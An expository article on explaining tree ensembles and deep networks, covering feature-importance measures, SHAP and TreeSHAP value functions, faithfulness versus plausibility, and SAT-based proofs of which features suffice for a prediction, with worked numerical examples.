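# Explaining tree ensembles and deep neural networks: how the methods work and how well they reflect the model

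## What tree ensembles and deep networks compute, and what an explanation claims

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to tell people why a trained model produced a given output. Most of this work concerns tree ensembles and deep neural networks. Tree ensembles combine many decision trees and often outperform neural networks on tabular data, such as loan applications or patient records. Deep neural networks pass their input through many layers of arithmetic. They dominate work on images, sound and text, and every large language model is one. Anyone who has the files of such a model can read every number in it, but those numbers don't include reasons for the model's outputs, which explanation methods try to supply. Different explanations may be meant to describe different things, so whether a method succeeds depends on what its explanation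 is meant to describe.

### From one tree to many

A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to input features, which are the variables a model receives, such as income or age. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow. The leaf at the end of the path holds the output. A training algorithm picks the features and thresholds that best separate the training examples. Exactly one path applies to each case, so a reader can write it out as a sentence, such as "The application failed because income was below one threshold and debt was above another."

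Small trees miss many patterns, and large ones tend to fit noise in their training data. A random forest reduces the problem by training many trees, each on a random sample of the examples and with a random choice of features at each split, and having them vote. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from the Iris data, a classic set of flower measurements. Three trees classify a flower with long sepals and very small petals. Two test petal width first and vote for the species setosa. The other starts with sepal length and votes for versicolor, so setosa wins two to one. Scikit-learn, a common software library, averages the class probabilities stored at the leaves instead of counting votes.

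Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. It starts from a constant guess, measures the error on each training example, fits a small tree to those errors, adds that tree's output (usually scaled down) to the running sum, and repeats, often hundreds of times. A late tree's output is therefore a correction to the sum of the earlier trees, not a prediction in its own right. In a boosted Iris model that Izza and colleagues work through, each species has two trees. For one flower, the setosa trees contribute 0.428 and 0.295, a total of 0.723, while the totals for the other two species are near −0.4. The model outputs setosa, the species with the largest total.

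### Layers, weights and activations

A deep network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. Without the nonlinear step, the whole network would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs. Training repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples.

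The transformer, the design behind current language models, adds some structure. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the rest as reading from and writing to a "residual stream", which is one running vector per token position. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, each weighted by a relevance score that the head computes. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

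$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ added. The last vector in the text yields a score for every possible next token. The sum is a gift to anyone who wants to explain the model, since it splits the result into contributions from individual components. It is also a little deceptive: each $a_k$ depends on everything already in the stream, so the contributions add up without being independent of one another.

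### Opaque with every number in view

An ensemble can be opaque even when every tree is open to inspection. A prediction from five hundred trees combines five hundred paths, each of which pushes the result slightly up or down, and no single path determines it. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies this difficulty using complexity theory. Among other problems, it analyzes checking whether a given set of input features, fixed at their current values, guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. For a single tree, an algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the tree's size. For an ensemble, the problem is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. It remains hard even if each tree has constant size, but several kinds of explanation become tractable when there are only a few trees. These are worst-case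 results, and a particular ensemble may be easy to explain, but they show that the difficulty comes from combining many trees rather than from the complexity of each one.

With networks the difficulty starts earlier because, as Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how a model learns, not what it learns. A weight of 2.0 between two units means little until somebody knows what those units respond to, and even then more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then enumerated its sub-networks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, most of them incompatible with one another. Full access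 to the weights of a seven-unit network was therefore not enough to single out one explanation. The researchers concede that large models may behave differently from this toy example, and networks trained on several gates at once already had fewer interpretations.

### A model with two inputs

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a much smaller model that makes the distinctions easier to see. The model has two yes/no inputs, A and B. If A = 1, the output is 1. If A = 0, the output is 1.5 when B = 1 and −0.5 when B = 0. The case to explain is A = 1, B = 1, where the output is 1.

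As a decision tree, the model tests A first and tests B only if A is 0. In the case at hand it never reads B. But other models give the same four outputs. A boosted pair of trees can do it: one tree splits on B alone and gives 1.25 or 0.25, and the other corrects the errors. So can a network with three hidden units, which compute ReLU(A), ReLU(B) and ReLU(A + B − 1), and an output of

$$-0.5 + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$$

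| A | B | Output | Sum in the boosted trees | Sum in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 − 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 + 0.25 | −0.5 + 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.75 | −0.5 + 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 − 0.25 | −0.5 + 1.5 + 2 − 2 |

The explanation "A is 1, so B plays no part" correctly describes the input-output behaviour of all three models, since changing B leaves the output at 1. But it correctly describes the internal computation of only the single tree. In the network, B adds 2, and a unit that is active only when both inputs are 1 subtracts the 2.

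### Four things to be right or wrong about

Behaviour and internal computation are both facts about the model. People also read explanations as statements about which features go together with which outcomes in the data, or about the real-world process that produced the data. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Chest X-rays are the clearest case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published systems, using COVID-negative images from one American hospital and positive ones from journal figures and websites. They then drew saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that contribute most to the output. The maps often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that tell left from right on an X-ray. To test whether these markers affected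 the predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted in the expected direction, and significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

So the maps were right about the model's behaviour. They were also right about the data, because the style of marker differed between the two sources and hence between sick and healthy patients. They were worthless as an account of the disease, and the networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The maps gave almost no information about internal computation, because a bright corner does not show which units detected the letter, or how.

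A feature score can also be reasonable as a statement about the data but false as one about the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and deliberately left out body mass index. They then computed SHAP scores, a popular kind of feature score, in two ways. The version that breaks the links between features gave body mass index a score of zero. The version that keeps the correlations gave it credit, because body mass index is correlated with features the model does use.

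Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two kinds of score should depend on the purpose, and their two further experiments support this. Simulated loan applicants who changed their features in the order of the model-true scores lowered their predicted risk much faster than those who followed the data-true scores. In the other experiment, the researchers generated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the data-true scores recovered more of those 40 than the model-true scores did.

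The answer to that gene search was known in advance. In real science it is not, so it is harder to justify drawing conclusions about the world from a model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect accuracy and a perfectly correct explanation of the model cannot justify such conclusions. Accuracy tests compare the model's outputs with outcomes in the world, and explanation tests compare the explanation with the model, so neither tests how the process in the world works.

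Suppose some biological process yields exactly the four outcomes of the two-input model. The tree and the network both predict it perfectly. A correct explanation of the tree leaves B out of the case A = 1, B = 1, while a correct explanation of the network includes B's effect and something else that cancels it. Those are different mechanisms, and a biologist could tell which one is real only by experimenting on the process itself or from independent knowledge of it.

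Researchers can build causal knowledge into a model so that its structure has to match. Oh and Jin accept that this works but point out that the structure then comes from the researchers' assumption, not from the explanation. Testing on more hospitals does not always help either. DeGrave and colleagues found that a difference in how patients were positioned persisted across both of their datasets, so a network could rely on it and still pass the outside test. The explanation therefore gives the scientist only a hypothesis worth checking. This limit does not affect many everyday uses. A bank that wants to know why its model refused an applicant, for example, does not need a theory of why people default.

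### Faithful, plausible, or both

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation of the X-ray networks that pointed only to the lungs would have been plausible to a radiologist but unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

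They argue that human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve even though the explanations always misreported what the model relied on.

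The meaning of "reasoning process" is less settled. One assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If reasoning means internal computation, the tree and the network above are a counterexample. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness by the model's behaviour on a particular input, but find this definition incomplete. An evaluator must still decide what the explanation claims, which altered inputs test that claim, and how to combine the results. Different choices can reverse the ranking of two explanations. This matters in practice because American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision.

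Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. The answer depends on the explanation's scope. A local explanation covers one output, while a global one covers the whole model. "A determines the output" is a good local explanation of the case A = 1, B = 1 but a bad global one, because when A = 0, changing B alone moves the output from −0.5 to 1.5.

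Most methods in use are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model after training. The alternative is to train a model whose structure people can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that such a model is readable without testing it. Researchers once treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of language models, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflect what drives the output.

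Each kind of evidence tests something different about explanations. A theorem can show that no method of a certain type can provide a certain guarantee, but only under the definitions it assumes. When researchers build a model themselves or plant a rule in its training data, they can check an explanation against the right answer, but the result may not carry over to ordinary models. Interventions such as the marker swap work on ordinary models and test whether the part or feature named in an explanation really changes the output. Researchers can also compare a language model's account of its own reasoning with what measurably changed its answer. With models trained to be readable, they can test how much accuracy is lost to readability and whether the readable part actually produces the output. User studies measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation, which the punctuation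 example shows is different from whether the explanation is faithful.

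## Feature scores computed from the branches of a tree ensemble

Every split in a decision tree tests a feature, so an obvious way to find out which features an ensemble relies on is to count the splits that use each one. Counting takes little computation, but it can rank features in the wrong order. Most current work instead uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. It takes more computation, but researchers have found ways to calculate it quickly from the branches of the trees.

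### Tallying splits and shuffling columns

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes three common ways to score a feature over a whole dataset. Split count is the number of times the ensemble splits on the feature. Gain is the total reduction in error (or in the mixing of classes) from those splits. Permutation importance does not use the branches. It is the increase in the model's error after shuffling the feature's values in the test data.

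Both tallies favour features with many possible thresholds. A yes/no feature can split the data in only one place, while a continuous feature such as age can split it in hundreds, and one of those splits will often fit noise by chance. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) trained random forests on one continuous and four categorical features, all unrelated to the outcome. All five received positive gain scores, and the categorical features with more categories scored higher. Someone who used gain to screen variables could therefore discard gender, often a strong predictor, and keep age. Boosted trees have the same bias. In a synthetic example from *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023), two pure-noise features ranked above a binary one by gain.

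The number of thresholds doesn't fully explain this bias, since *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) also notes it in forests that choose their splits at random. The paper also describes masking, in which several features carry the same information but some may be given the credit for the whole group, making the rest look unimportant.

Lundberg and colleagues found a stranger fault, which they call inconsistency, where a feature's score can fall even though the model relies on it more. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 80 if they have both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. A second model is the same but adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so it relies on cough more. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, while the second splits on cough first because cough now matters more. Yet cough's gain,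 measured as the drop in mean squared error, falls from 800 to 625, and its split count falls from two to one. The gain falls because most of the risk depends on having both symptoms, so the larger drop in error comes at the lower split, whichever feature it uses.

Permutation importance doesn't have this problem, but shuffling can create cases that could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of children who are retired, and proposes ways to restrict the shuffling. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes a less extreme case, in which two features rise and fall together. The training data lie along a diagonal, but the shuffled data fill the whole square. Much of the score then reflects the forest's predictions in regions with little or no training data, and in simulations this exaggerates the importance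 of correlated features.

### Averaging over every order

None of these three measures shows which features mattered for a single prediction, such as one applicant's refusal. The Saabas method, an early method for single predictions, follows the input down the tree and credits each split's feature with the resulting change in the average output. For a patient with both symptoms in the first fever model, the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split. Fever gets 20 and cough gets 40, although both symptoms affect the model's output in the same way. If the tree had split on cough first, the scores would be swapped.

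The Shapley value removes this dependence on a single order by averaging over all of them. For a feature $i$ among a set $N$ of $M$ features, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and the value function $v$ assigns a value to the output when only those features are known. The bracketed term is the change in that value when feature $i$ is revealed next. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

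Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only way to divide a total while meeting four conditions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains them in terms of salaries. The salaries must add up to the company's profit. Employees who contribute nothing get nothing, and those who contribute equally get equal pay. Someone who works for two companies earns the sum of what each job would pay on its own. This last condition makes the Shapley value convenient for ensembles, because a feature's score for the whole model is the sum of its scores for the individual trees.

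The theorem does not determine $v$. A tree has no defined output for "A is 1 and B is unknown", so somebody has to supply one. SHAP scores use an average output. Take the two-input model from the previous section, with all four inputs equally likely, and again explain the case A = 1, B = 1:

| What is known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| A = 1 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 1.25 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 |

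Revealing A first raises the output by 0.25, and revealing it after B lowers the output by 0.25. A's SHAP score is the average of the two changes, which is 0. Revealing B first adds 0.5, and revealing it after A adds nothing, so B's score is 0.25. The scores add up to the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.75, as SHAP requires. But A scores zero even though it guarantees the output by itself, and the whole difference is attributed to B, which has no effect once A is 1. Létoffé and colleagues use the example to argue that SHAP scores can mislead, and related theorems show that it is not an isolated case.

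Lundberg and colleagues also define SHAP interaction values, which help explain the zero. These values separate a feature's own effect from its joint effect with each other feature, and split each joint effect equally between the pair. Here A's own effect is 0.25, B's is 0.5, and their joint effect is −0.5. A's half of the joint effect is −0.25, which cancels its own effect.

SHAP scores fix the problem in the fever example. Fever and cough each get 30 in the first model. In the second, which relies more on cough, cough gets 35 and fever still gets 30. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points of extra risk in the first model, the most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. This is evidence that people find the scores plausible, but not that the scores reflect the model faithfully.

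### How TreeSHAP gets through a tree

The formula sums over subsets of features, and $M$ features have $2^M$ subsets, which is more than $10^{30}$ for 100 features. Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact scores by sending all the subsets down the tree together instead of listing them.

For example, suppose the two-input model was trained on ten cases: four with A = 1 and B = 1, one with A = 1 and B = 0, one with A = 0 and B = 1, and four with A = 0 and B = 0. The average output over these cases is 0.45. The tree tests A first, and tests B only if A is 0.

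At each split, subsets that include the feature being split on follow the branch the input takes. Subsets without it go down both branches, in proportion to how many training cases went each way. So for each feature on the path to a leaf, the algorithm needs the share that continues along the path when the feature is known and the share that continues when it is unknown. The first is 1 if the input goes that way and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the fraction of training cases that went that way.

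In the Shapley formula, a subset's weight depends on its size, so adding up the subsets that reach each branch isn't enough. The algorithm instead carries a short list down the tree, with a separate weight for each possible subset size. EXTEND updates the list whenever a new feature appears on the path, and UNWIND reverses this by removing a feature. The algorithm needs UNWIND when a path splits on the same feature twice, because it would otherwise count that feature as two.

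At a leaf, it takes each feature on the path in turn, unwinds it, and adds up the weights that remain. It multiplies this sum by the known share minus the unknown share, and then by the leaf's output. The result goes into that feature's running score. For the case A = 1, B = 1, the three leaves contribute as follows:

| Leaf | Output | A: known / unknown share | B: known / unknown share | Added to A | Added to B |
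|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 / 0.5 | not on the path | +0.50 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 1.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.2 | −0.45 | +0.30 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | −0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The share reaching the middle leaf is 0 if A is known and 0.5 if A is unknown, so the average is 0.25. B's entry for this leaf is therefore 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) × 1.5 = 0.30.

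A leaf at depth $D$ has at most $D$ features above it, and unwinding each takes about $D$ operations, so the procedure takes about $D^2$ operations per leaf. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, the total running time is $O(TLD^2)$, compared with $O(TL2^M)$ for the direct calculation. The number of features, $M$, is no longer in the exponent because a leaf adds nothing to the score of a feature that isn't on its path. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, trained on 100 features, took 0.08 seconds.

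At that speed, researchers can explain every prediction in a dataset and look for patterns among the explanations. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg and colleagues did this for mortality in the US population, chronic kidney disease and the length of hospital procedures. They found rare mortality risk factors with large effects on the people who have them, which averaging over everyone tends to hide. They also found groups of people who shared the same reasons for high risk, and interactions between risk factors for kidney disease.

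For the hospital model, the researchers scored each feature's contribution to the model's error over time. To test these scores, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the scores for one of the rooms showed when it began. This is the best evidence of faithfulness among these results, because the researchers knew which labels they had swapped and when. The findings about mortality and kidney disease describe only what the models learned.

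### One function, two trees

The calculation above uses the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, in which the training counts stored in the tree stand in for unknown features. The interventional version uses a set of baseline cases instead. It compares the input with one baseline case at a time, gives every unknown feature that case's value, and runs the model on the resulting mixture. The final score is an average over the baselines. With the ten training cases as baselines, the scores for A = 1, B = 1 come out like this:

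| Baseline case | Number of cases | Output minus baseline output | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

These scores are the same as the path-dependent ones. This tree tests A first, but a tree that tests B first and then A on both sides can compute exactly the same function. With that tree, the interventional scores stay at 0.15 and 0.40, because the table uses only the model's outputs. The path-dependent scores change to 0.225 for A and 0.325 for B.

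The change comes from a single entry in the value function, the average output when only B = 1 is known. In the tree with A at the top, A is unknown at the first split, so the algorithm gives each branch half the weight, and the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25. In the tree with B at the top, the algorithm first follows the B = 1 branch. Four of the five training cases there have A = 1, so the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1.

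Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, attribute the problem to an implicit assumption in the path-dependent algorithm. When the algorithm reaches a split on an unknown feature, it treats that feature as independent of the known ones, given the splits higher in the tree. In the example, A and B usually agree, so the assumption is false and the order of the splits affects the scores.

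The figure of 1.1 happens to be the true average among the cases with B = 1, but the B-first tree is still unreliable. For the input A = 0, B = 1, it gives an average output of 0.5 when only A is known, while the training cases with A = 0 average −0.1. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that the path-dependent value function in general estimates neither the average over matching cases nor the interventional average, however large the training set.

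Filom and colleagues give a more worrying example than the toy one, in which two trees compute the same function of two features. The trees' first splits separate the data almost equally well, so a training algorithm could plausibly produce either tree. For 27% of the data, the output is about 0.74 below average. With the parameters that Filom and colleagues chose, one tree's path-dependent scores in this region are about −0.49 for the first feature and −0.25 for the second, while the other tree's are −0.29 and −0.45. The interventional scores are −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees. A lender that used path-dependent scores to report the main reason for a refusal could therefore name a different feature depending on which tree the training happened to produce.

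So path-dependent scores depend on the structure of the trees, while interventional scores depend only on the model's behaviour and the choice of baselines. The running time for interventional scores grows with the number of baseline cases, and the documentation for the SHAP software recommends between 100 and 1,000, which leaves some sampling error. Filom and colleagues avoid this trade-off for CatBoost, a boosting library whose trees use the same split across each level, with an algorithm that computes exact interventional scores using the whole training set as the baseline.

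It is less clear how often the difference matters in practice. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) compared the two versions on synthetic and medical data and found that they differed far less from each other than either did from a third method, which the paper proposes.

Campbell and colleagues think that a feature the tree didn't use for a particular case should get a score of zero. Both versions can give such a feature a nonzero score. In the A-first tree, the input A = 1, B = 1 never reaches the test of B, yet B gets the higher score. In a random forest trained on the gene activity of 295 breast cancer patients, they found that TreeSHAP's scores for unused features could be as large as its average score over all features. Their method, Eject, follows the input down the tree, stops at the first unknown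 feature, and returns the average stored at that point.

If the starting value is the training average, Eject gives A the whole 0.55 and B nothing for the A-first tree. For the B-first tree, it gives A −0.05 and B 0.60. These scores may fairly describe each tree's internal computation, but both trees compute the same function, and as a description of that function they are much less stable than the scores Eject was meant to improve on.

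### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over value functions also applies to models other than trees. Chen and colleagues called interventional scores "true to the model" and observational scores "true to the data". Observational scores use the model's average output over cases that match the known features.

Interventional scores have the advantage that a feature the model ignores gets zero, which seems essential when explaining why a particular model refused a particular person. The usual objection, which critics also raise against permutation importance, is that the mixtures of input and baseline may be unlike any real case. The ten-case example has a mild form of this problem. B's score of 0.40 comes entirely from the comparison with the baseline A = 0, B = 0, specifically from the model's output of 1.5 for the mixture A = 0, B = 1. Only one of the ten training cases has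 those values.

Defenders of observational scores want to use only realistic cases. They also argue, as Zhou and colleagues report, that interventional scores can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature. For instance, if a lender left ethnicity out of a model that uses postcode, ethnicity would get an interventional score of zero even if postcode were a close substitute for it. An observational score could reveal the connection, but for the same reason it can give credit to a feature that was never in the model, as happened with body mass index in the mortality example.

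Observational scores are also much harder to compute, because every subset of features needs its own estimate of how the remaining features behave. Path-dependent TreeSHAP was meant to reduce this computation, but it relies on a hidden assumption. Zhou and colleagues fit a small tree to the model's outputs and train further models to predict which branch a case would take. Others group correlated features and assign credit to the groups, which Filom and colleagues describe as a bridge between the two approaches.

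*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between interventional and observational scores "a source of controversy". Chen and colleagues recommend choosing by purpose. On that view, a refused applicant needs interventional scores, and an audit of indirect discrimination needs observational ones. Either way, a SHAP score reported without its value function and baselines is incomplete.

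### Comparing two predictions leaf by leaf

A boosted ensemble adds up one leaf value per tree, and Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, proposes to explain predictions directly from those numbers. An input that passes through $M$ trees (here $M$ counts trees, not features) becomes a list of $M$ coordinates,

$$\varphi(x) = (v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_M)$$

where $v_m$ is the value of the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $m$. The model's raw score is the sum of the list. To explain why one applicant scored lower than another, Luzio subtracts one list from the other. Every tree in which both applicants reach the same leaf contributes zero, and the remaining differences add up exactly to the gap between the scores.

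A list of trees would not help an applicant much, so Luzio assigns each tree's difference in output to the feature at the split where the two paths first separate. In one example, a rejected applicant for a home-equity credit line and an accepted one differ by 2.734 in the model's raw units. Credit-card balances, measured as a share of the limit, account for 2.260 of this difference across 75 trees, and four other features account for the rest.

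Luzio used this idea to build a recourse method, which tells rejected people what to change. It finds a suitable accepted case and recommends changes that move the person towards it. The tests used ensembles of 300 trees on five datasets: two on credit, one on income and two on company bankruptcy. Over 2,060 explanations, the listed differences matched the gap between scores to within $6.2 \times 10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. The model accepted about 97% or more of the altered profiles. But on the home-equity data, the method changed 58% of the features, compared with 14% for a rival method called NICE.

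Those acceptance rates are weak evidence of the quality of the explanations. When Luzio replaced the specially chosen accepted case with an arbitrary one, the acceptance rate hardly changed, since copying an accepted profile tends to produce another acceptable one. Many of the recommended changes were also impossible, such as having opened one's accounts three years earlier. When only feasible changes were allowed, on the three datasets where Luzio could identify them, the acceptance rate averaged 57% for the new method and 41% for NICE. On the income data, two older methods did better than the new one.

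Exact arithmetic over leaves also does not determine how to turn the trees' contributions into feature scores. In the two-input model, the outputs for A = 1, B = 1 and A = 0, B = 0 differ by 1.5. All of that difference is credited to the feature where the two paths separate, which is A in the A-first tree and B in the B-first tree. The list of features therefore depends on how training happened to arrange the tree, as path-dependent scores do. It also depends on the comparison case, much as SHAP scores depend on the baseline.

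A feature's share of the gap also does not predict how much the score would change if the applicant changed that feature alone. In the home-equity example, cutting the card balances to the accepted applicant's level would raise the raw score by 1.110, less than half of the 2.260 attributed to them in the explanation. The rest depends on other features changing too. Luzio reports both numbers and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether such explanations help compliance officers.

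## Proving which features settle a prediction

Feature scores divide the credit for a prediction among the features, but they don't show which features are enough to produce it. Researchers in logic-based explainability try to find those features and prove they are enough. They hold some features at their current values, let the others take any value, and use a solver to check whether the prediction can change. In the two-input model, A alone is enough, although its SHAP score was zero.

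### What is enough and what could change

Let $v$ be the input in question, $F$ the set of all features, $\kappa(x)$ the class that the model assigns to an input $x$, and $c = \kappa(v)$ the prediction. A sufficient set, or abductive explanation, is a set $S$ of features such that

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Bigr] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

and removing any feature from $S$ would break the guarantee. In words, every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $S$ gets the same prediction. A contrastive set is a set $Y$ such that

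$$\exists x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i \in F \setminus Y} x_i = v_i\Bigr] \land \kappa(x) \neq c$$

again with no feature to spare. Here some change to the features in $Y$ alone gives a different prediction. Both definitions depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two trees that compute the same function always have the same sufficient sets. Path-dependent SHAP scores lack this property.

Suppose a lender's model accepts anyone with a high income who also has either low debts or a guarantor, and one applicant has all three. The two sufficient sets are income with debts and income with the guarantor, because either pair guarantees acceptance. The contrastive sets are income alone, and debts together with the guarantor.

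Each kind of set determines the other, because a set of features guarantees the prediction exactly when it contains at least one member of every contrastive set. If it contained no member of some contrastive set, all the features in that contrastive set would be free to vary, and the prediction could change. Conversely, if a set doesn't guarantee the prediction, some input agrees with $v$ on that set but gets another prediction, and the features on which it differs from $v$ must include a contrastive set. For the applicant, the smallest sets with at least one feature from each contrastive set are income plus debts and income plus guarantor. Applying the same rule to these two sets gives back the contrastive sets.

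A sufficient set from which no feature can be removed may still be larger than another sufficient set. Izza and colleagues use the link with contrastive sets to find the sufficient set with the fewest features. Their algorithm picks the smallest set that contains a member of every contrastive set found so far, and stops if that set guarantees the prediction. If it doesn't, the algorithm adds as many features as it can while still allowing the prediction to change, and the features left out form a new contrastive set.

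For the applicant, the algorithm first tries the empty set, which doesn't guarantee the prediction. Adding debts and the guarantor still doesn't guarantee it, so the remaining feature, income, is a contrastive set. The algorithm next tries income alone. That fails too, but adding either of the other features would give a guarantee, so debts and the guarantor form another contrastive set. The algorithm then tries income and debts, which together guarantee the prediction.

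### One petal measurement is enough

The flower that the boosted Iris model from the first section classified as setosa has a sepal length of 5.1, a sepal width of 3.5, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.2. Izza and colleagues show that its petal length alone guarantees the prediction:

| Species | Score for this flower | Highest possible score with petal length 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 0.72284 | 0.72284 |
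| Versicolor | −0.40355 | 0.64125 |
| Virginica | −0.41645 | −0.41645 |

The setosa trees test only petal length, so setosa's score cannot change while petal length is fixed. The virginica trees test petal length first and, for short petals, test nothing else, so only versicolor's score can increase. Its two trees contribute at most 0.36131 and 0.27994, when the sepal is narrower than 2.95 and the petal narrower than 1.7. Setosa therefore wins by at least 0.08159.

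No other sufficient set exists for this flower. Lengthening the petal to 5 without changing the other measurements would give virginica a score of 0.16249 and setosa a score of −0.41527. Petal length is therefore a contrastive set by itself, and every sufficient set must include it.

### Turning trees into clauses

In this example, adding up the best leaf of each tree gives the right answer because a single flower can reach both versicolor leaves. In a larger ensemble, the best leaf of one tree might require a narrow sepal and the best leaf of another a wide one, so no flower could reach both. A SAT solver can deal with such conflicts. It takes a formula of true/false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows how to write a random forest as such a formula.

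The translation first turns each threshold into a true/false variable. The boosted Iris trees compare petal length only with 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85, so four variables ("petal length is below 2.45", and so on) capture everything the model uses about petal length. Extra clauses keep the variables consistent, since a length below 2.45 is also below 3. Each path through a tree becomes a rule. In the three-tree Iris forest from earlier, one rule is that if petal width is at most 0.75, the second tree votes for setosa. Further clauses make every tree cast exactly one vote, and the last part of the formula requires a rival class to win the vote.

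To test a set of features, the program adds clauses that fix those features at their current values and runs the solver. If the solver finds a solution, it describes an input with the same values for these features but a different prediction, so the set is not sufficient. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the set guarantees the prediction.

Boosted trees add up decimal numbers, which are awkward to express in pure true/false logic. Izza and colleagues therefore use a MaxSAT solver, which searches for the solution with the highest total weight. It maximizes a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score, subject to the rules for the trees. With petal length fixed at 1.4, the maximum for versicolor is −0.08159. Because this is negative, versicolor cannot outscore the predicted class. The program repeats the test for each rival class and can stop a search as soon as it knows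 whether the maximum is negative.

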